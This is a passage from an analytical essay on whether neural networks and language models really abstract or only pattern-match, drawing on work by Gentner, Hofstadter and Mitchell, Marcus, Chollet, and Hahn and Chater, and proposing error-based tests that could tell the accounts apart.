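A model may also have a general abstraction that works unreliably because other processes interfere with it. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on small transformers that learned to add as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks formed a general method while they still contained memorised answers, and their test scores stayed low until further training removed the memorised answers. A network tested during that time would have failed even though it already contained the general method. Even fully trained networks can contain a general method alongside a cruder one that interferes with it.

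These possibilities lead to different patterns of error. If the abstraction is local, failures should fall on one side of a boundary and recur when the test is repeated. If a general method is competing with memorised answers, the errors should resemble those answers. Random slips would affect different questions each time the test is run. An average score does not show these patterns, which is a reason to publish the individual answers and to run each question several times.

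The spreadsheet of fathers and sons does not have even a partial abstraction, because it contains only the pairs someone entered and has nothing to apply to a new family. A critic may still object that partial abstraction is too loose a standard, but the more serious risk is that an enthusiast will narrow the claimed range after each failure until it covers only the successes. To prevent this, the claim has to specify its range before the test. For example, a few well-chosen questions could refute the claim that a model can invert "father of" for any names in its prompt, but failures to reverse facts stored in its weights would not.

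## Whether matching by analogy can be abstraction

Critics often contrast abstraction with pattern matching, which they take to mean answering based on similarity to stored examples. The contrast is clear when the similarity is between words or letters, but much less clear when it is between relations, as in an analogy.

### Three ways to move a letter

Suppose three systems learn to move the first letter of a string to the end. They have seen K R T become R T K, M B S become B S M, and P D G become D G P.

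A copier finds the stored string that shares the most letters with the new one, in the same places, and repeats its answer. An aligner also keeps the stored cases but matches letters by their roles, so it pairs the first letter of the new string with the first letter of the old one. A rule system keeps no cases, only the rule

xY → Yx

where x is a variable for any single letter and Y is a variable for everything after it. Each system has also learned, in its own way, to double the last letter of a string.

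| Question | Right answer | Copier | Aligner | Rule system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New letters: F J L | J L F | A stored answer, such as R T K | J L F | J L F |
| Longer string: F J L Q | J L Q F | A stored answer | J L Q F, if it can treat "the rest" as a unit | J L Q F |
| Inverse: what became J L F? | F J L | A stored string, such as K R T | F J L | F J L, if it can run the rule backwards |
| Combination: move the first letter of F J L, then double the last | J L F F | A stored answer | J L F F | J L F F |

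The aligner solves the first problem by pairing K with F, R with J and T with L. Since K ended up last, F should too. A four-letter string has one letter too many for this pairing, so the aligner succeeds only if it pairs the group R T with the group J L Q. For the inverse, it matches J L F to the stored answer R T K, looks up the original string, K R T, and replaces the letters to get F J L. A rule system may do worse here, because if it can only check whether a string fits the left side of a rule, it cannot go back from J L F, just as the toy memory could not get from Mark to Paul by multiplying by W.

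The longer string is not quite a fair test of any of them, because all three training examples also fit the rule "move the last two letters to the front", which turns F J L Q into L Q F J. A learner that gives this answer may have abstracted well from examples that did not determine which rule was meant.

Tests with new letters easily identify the copier, but none of the four questions reliably distinguishes the aligner from the rule system. Yet it isn't obvious that the aligner has an abstraction. It uses the relation "first in the string, last in the answer", but it may store that relation only as part of a case about K, R and T.

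### How comparison can produce a rule

The aligner is a simple version of structure mapping, a theory of analogy that the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983. The theory's usual example compares an atom with the solar system. An electron corresponds to a planet because it orbits a nucleus as a planet orbits the sun. The sun's heat and color don't matter to the match.

*Similarity and the development of rules* (Gentner and Medina, 1998) describes how a computer program based on the theory finds such a mapping. The program first pairs everything in the two descriptions that matches at all, which produces many contradictory pairings. It then joins these into consistent groups, in which each item has only one partner and, if two relations correspond, the things they relate correspond too. Finally, it combines the groups into one or a few overall mappings, preferring relations that are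 themselves connected, for example by cause and effect. If something known about the solar system is attached to the shared structure but missing from the description of the atom, the program suggests it as an inference about the atom.

The program can also compare two descriptions, such as those of K R T and M B S, and save only the structure they share, without the particular letters. Gentner and Medina argue that repeated comparison gradually replaces objects with variables in this way, so that a learner that starts by aligning examples can end up with a schema that works as a rule.

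Their evidence comes from young children. In one experiment, four-year-olds saw a pattern such as a small, a large and a small circle and chose which of two others went with it best. They could match it to another pattern of sizes, but did no better than chance when the matching pattern was light, dark, light. After practice with feedback on the easier matches, they chose the right pattern 74 per cent of the time on the harder ones, up from 41 per cent. Gentner and Medina think that the children at first represented "bigger" and "darker" as unrelated, and that comparison led them to represent both as "greater", in size or in shading.

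Another experiment had better controls. Three-year-olds had to find a sticker under the object in their own set that had the same relative size as one in the experimenter's set. They could be misled by an object that looked identical to the experimenter's but was in the wrong position. With detailed objects they scored 32 per cent, about chance. Names that conveyed no relation did not help, but children who learned to call the objects "Daddy", "Mommy" and "Baby" scored 79 per cent. These children still did much better than the others four weeks later, without the labels.

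These results are good evidence that practice and language help children notice relations, but weaker evidence that the children had acquired rules. Gentner and Medina define a rule as an explicit schema with variables that the person could readily state, and a child can pick the right pattern or find a sticker without having such a schema.

The theory also requires the learner to bring the right cases together. In a study that Gentner and Medina describe, people read roughly a hundred proverbs and wrote down any earlier ones that came to mind. A proverb about a beard reminded them of another about a beard much more often than of one with the same point, although they later rated the proverbs with the same point as better matches. A learner that retrieves cases by surface similarity may therefore rarely make the comparisons that could produce a rule.

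Whether analogy is abstraction or only leads to it depends partly on how the terms are defined. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas point out in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* that Gentner's original theory treated abstraction as a kind of similarity separate from analogy, whereas later work counts abstraction as one of the processes of analogical reasoning.

### Concepts as packages of analogies

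Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, defines a concept as "a package of analogies". His former collaborator Mitchell (2021) similarly holds in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* that analogy drives abstraction. Her example is the concept of a bridge, which people extend from structures over rivers to the bridge of a song, a bridge loan and bridging the gender gap. It would be hard to write a rule that covers all of these, and people don't need one to understand a new use.

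Mitchell objects that structure mapping starts too late, after someone has described both situations in a suitable form. The Golden Gate Bridge might be described as a relation among three things, the bridge and the land on each side. Joe Biden called himself a bridge to a future generation of leaders, and the natural description of that relates only two things. A program that pairs relations by their form would not match the two descriptions, although people see the connection at once.

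The aligner has the same problem with F J L Q. It can solve it if the description includes "the first letter" and "the rest", but not if it has only "the first, second and third letters". Most of the difficulty is in finding the right description, and matching is easy after that. Structure mapping has a partial answer. Petersen and colleagues list ways of changing a description to improve a match, such as grouping the planets when comparing them with electrons, and the same operation would group J L Q. Mitchell replies that in the published examples the program still relies almost entirely on another component for its descriptions.

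Hofstadter and Mitchell's own program, Copycat, works on letter-string problems and builds its descriptions while it searches for the mapping. Small routines propose groups and links, partly at random. Each discovery makes related concepts more active, which affects what the routines search for. If the program detects that a string such as ppqqrrss consists of pairs, it can replace "letter" with "group of letters" and so change the whole last pair.

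Copycat is a good model of how someone might stretch a concept. But Mitchell acknowledges that she and Hofstadter supplied its concepts, including "successor" and "group", by hand, so it is poor evidence that analogy creates concepts.

### Variables and programs

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus argued that minds need variables, and operations that treat every value of a variable alike. One of his examples was a simple network trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which end in 0. When shown 1111, people copy it, but the network typically gives 1110. Its last output unit only had to produce 0 in training, and what the other units learned about copying did not affect that unit's connections. Marcus was arguing against networks that were supposed to explain thought without variables, and did not claim that no network could have them.

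The even numbers also fit the rule "copy the first three digits and write 0", so the network's answer is consistent with its training. But people reliably prefer the simpler rule, and a theory of human thought has to explain why. The example also applies only partly to transformers, which process every position in a text with the same weights. A transformer can still fail in a similar way with a word it has seen in too few contexts, as the networks in the SCAN experiments did with "jump".

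Gentner and Medina accept much of Marcus's point. They hold that comparison works on structured symbols and belongs in the same system as rules, not in a separate system of associations, so their theory is closer to his than it first appears. The aligner can form a new rule by comparison only because it can already represent "first" and "last" and track which letter has which role. A defender of Marcus can say that comparison explains where particular rules come from but assumes the machinery that makes rules possible. That seems right, and it means a network that aligned relations in this way would fall under the second half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, as a symbol system implemented in a network.

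Gentner and Medina also argue in the other direction, drawing on Wittgenstein, that people who follow rules need a sense of which new cases are relevantly like the old ones. A rule such as "add 2" doesn't determine by itself what counts as following it, and a further rule for applying it would raise the same problem. This argument is persuasive for "bridge" or "father", where someone has to decide whether a stepfather counts. It is less persuasive for xY → Yx, because any string with at least one letter fits the left side exactly, and a computer can apply the rule without judging how similar F J L is to anything.

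François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, instead distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. Abstraction based on values compares things by how far apart they are, as in recognising a face under new lighting. Abstraction based on programs looks for the same structure in two procedures, as in noticing that sorting numbers and alphabetising names use the same steps with a different comparison. He has argued that deep learning is good at the first and bad at the second.

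Chollet counts both as forms of analogy, so his distinction supports the critics only against systems like the copier. The aligner looks for shared structure, so his distinction groups it with the rule system. Nor does the distinction simply separate networks from programs, because distances in a continuous space can represent a relation. Minegishi and colleagues' networks appeared to find each item's counterpart by adding the same vector. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, found that six language models' completions of word analogies fitted this pattern of adding a constant vector better than people's did. However, they measured the fit in a separate set of word vectors, not inside the models.

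### Averages over compressed memories

In a 2021 online discussion of GPT-3, one participant proposed how a model could seem to abstract without doing so. The model would learn some real regularities early in training, such as English grammar, and use them to compress and store an enormous amount of text. To answer a prompt, it would take something like an average over all the stored texts that the prompt resembles. Accidental features of those texts would cancel out, while deeper patterns that many of them share would add up.

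The main example was sorting a list. A model might have no procedure for sorting, but it has compressed memories of many programming tutorials that show a short list before and after sorting. Averaging these memories, with some help from a real ability to compare small numbers, would usually let the model sort a short list of small numbers, but it wouldn't teach the model that a list can be any length. The participant's test for "real" abstraction was reliability across contexts. GPT-3's grammar was reliable and so counted as real, but whether it could sort a list depended on how the prompt was worded.

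How much averaging can achieve depends on what the model has stored. Suppose the model chooses the last letter of the answer for F J L by a vote among the three cases from the first example.

| What each case contributes | Vote of K R T | Vote of M B S | Vote of P D G |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter that came last in its answer | K | M | P |
| The position that letter came from | F | F | F |

Averaging the three remembered cases gives F if they contribute positions, but gives no answer if they contribute letters, because the letters cancel out. Averaging strengthens a relation that the cases already encode, but it can't produce one from letters alone. So a model that succeeded with new letters by averaging would need some representation of position, which is the abstraction in question.

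The proposal fits some later evidence. For example, in Hofmann and colleagues' study of adjectives, GPT-J gave more weight to nouns that occur often, as an average over stored text would. The proposal fits less well with Llama 3 70B's completion of patterns of randomly chosen words, because it is hard to see which stored texts could have supplied the answers.

Reliability can be evidence of abstraction, but it is a poor definition of it. The spreadsheet of fathers and sons is perfectly reliable, and a network with a general method of addition can be unreliable. Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, similarly objected that a proposed distinction between rules and similarity turned a consequence of each kind of process into its definition. If abstraction is defined as reliable performance, reliability can no longer be evidence for it.

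Another online writer objected to the phrase "just pattern matching". It is true in some sense, since networks detect patterns in their input. But people use it to suggest that models only memorise, or that they cannot handle anything unlike their training data, and those are separate claims that need their own evidence. One counterexample was a small network trained on records of Othello games. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, the moves it predicted changed to suit the altered board.

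The objection is fair. In Chang and colleagues' coverage principle, pattern matching means substituting fragments that have behaved alike in training. Marcus's "template matching" and averaging over compressed tutorials are two other processes, and a system could do any one of the three without the others. But the Othello network doesn't refute every version of the charge, because results from one board game are weak evidence about what a language model does with a word problem.

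### Rules and similarity

A more precise vocabulary might settle the matter, if rules and similarity lead to different answers. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, begin with an argument that they cannot. Any procedure for judging similarity is itself a kind of rule. And any rule R can be rewritten as a measure of dissimilarity between two inputs:

D(x, y) = 0 if R(x) = R(y), and 1 otherwise

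If R classifies animals only as dogs or not dogs, every dog is perfectly similar to every other dog under R, so a system that answers by similarity will always agree with the rule.

Hahn and Chater reject this trick because similarity should come in degrees and depend on shared properties. They propose to distinguish rules from similarity by how a system matches a new item to what it has stored. A rule must match completely and be more abstract than the item. For example, "If it barks and is furry, it is a dog" ignores size and colour. Similarity allows a partial match between two equally specific descriptions.

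| | Stored description as specific as the new item | Stored description more abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Complete match required | Bare memory, which recognises only what it has stored | Rule |
| Partial match allowed | Similarity to stored cases | Some kinds of prototype |

The same piece of knowledge can be used as a rule or as the basis for an analogy. Someone who knows that monkeys like bananas can apply this as a rule to a particular monkey, or guess that gorillas like bananas too because they are similar to monkeys.

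In this scheme, the aligner answers by similarity, because it partially matches F J L to the equally specific K R T. Once it has replaced the letters with variables, it is using a rule. But abstractness in this scheme is relative, and Hahn and Chater stress that a system can compare cases by similarity using very abstract descriptions of them. They note that similarity over structured descriptions is often called analogy. Gentner and Markman (1997) argue that ordinary similarity and analogy depend on the same process of aligning structures. So evidence that a model represents relations abstractly is not by itself evidence that it uses rules.

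In artificial grammar experiments, people memorise strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow them. They do slightly better than chance even when the new strings use different letters. This need not mean that they have learned the rules, because Hahn and Chater describe models that match or exceed human performance by storing the strings and finding the analogy only when a new one arrives. Similarly, a language model that solves analogies in a shuffled alphabet is doing more than copying letters, but it could be either aligning one string with another or applying rules.

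Extrapolation is harder to explain by similarity. Suppose people learn to press a button for longer when a shape is larger, and then see a shape larger than any they have seen before. If they press for longer than they ever have, they can't be repeating the response to the nearest stored case. Hahn and Chater count this as strong evidence against similarity, but not evidence that people use a rule, since a network with a single connection could do the same.

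Hahn and Chater also argue that the standard networks of 1998 used neither rules nor similarity, because they did not match the input to any stored description. This may not hold for transformers. Part of the toy memory, b aᵀ, responds to an input x with (aᵀx)b, which is b scaled by how far x overlaps with the stored a. Hahn and Chater allow that such a product can count as similarity if the vectors have a standard length. Transformers regularly rescale their internal vectors, and their attention heads compare parts of the text in much the same way, so they may come closer to using similarity than the earlier networks did.

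Tenenbaum, then a psychologist at Stanford, argued that the distinction is not fundamental, since both kinds of generalisation are special cases of Bayesian learning. With the letter strings, for instance, a Bayesian learner that has seen only three-letter examples should divide its confidence between "move the first letter to the end" and "move the last two to the front", so its answers for F J L Q would look uncertain and graded. After one four-letter example, it would put nearly all its confidence in one rule, and its answers would look like rule-following. Tenenbaum added that the distinction may still be useful for describing the steps a mind takes to approximate such learning.

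### What could still separate the positions

Errors may show better than right answers whether a learner is applying a rule or comparing new strings with stored cases. Hahn and Chater suggest looking at what happens when memory fails. A person who misremembers a rule as "move the last letter to the front" will get nearly every string wrong in the same way, while a person who misremembers one stored case should go wrong only on strings close to it. They knew of nobody who had used this contrast. It may not always separate the two, because a learner who had merged all the cases into a single prototype might also make the same error everywhere.

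With a network, researchers can cause the failure themselves. Li and Webb's flip rate is close to such a test, since in most of their networks one change switched the answers to nearly all new prompts. We would expect this if a single state represented the rule for every prompt, but it would be unlikely if the answers came from separate stored cases. Researchers could also remove a few cases from the training data and retrain the network. A network that relies on stored cases should get worse mainly on problems that resemble the missing ones, whereas one that has a rule should hardly change, provided the remaining cases still determine the rule.

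A system that only aligns new problems with examples can solve F J L when K R T and its answer are in the prompt, but not after they are removed, because it then has nothing to align F J L with. If a system can still move the letter without the examples, and does so equally well for letters unlike any it was trained on, it has probably kept something like Gentner's schema.

If these tests showed that a model is an aligner that needs its example each time, Marcus would presumably deny that it had learned an abstraction, while Mitchell might see the beginnings of one, even if they agreed about everything the model does. The minimal definition supports Mitchell's view slightly more, because it requires the state to be separate from particular instances but not to last for any minimum time. An aligner meets that condition if, while answering, it represents "first" and "last" separately from the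 letters in those positions.
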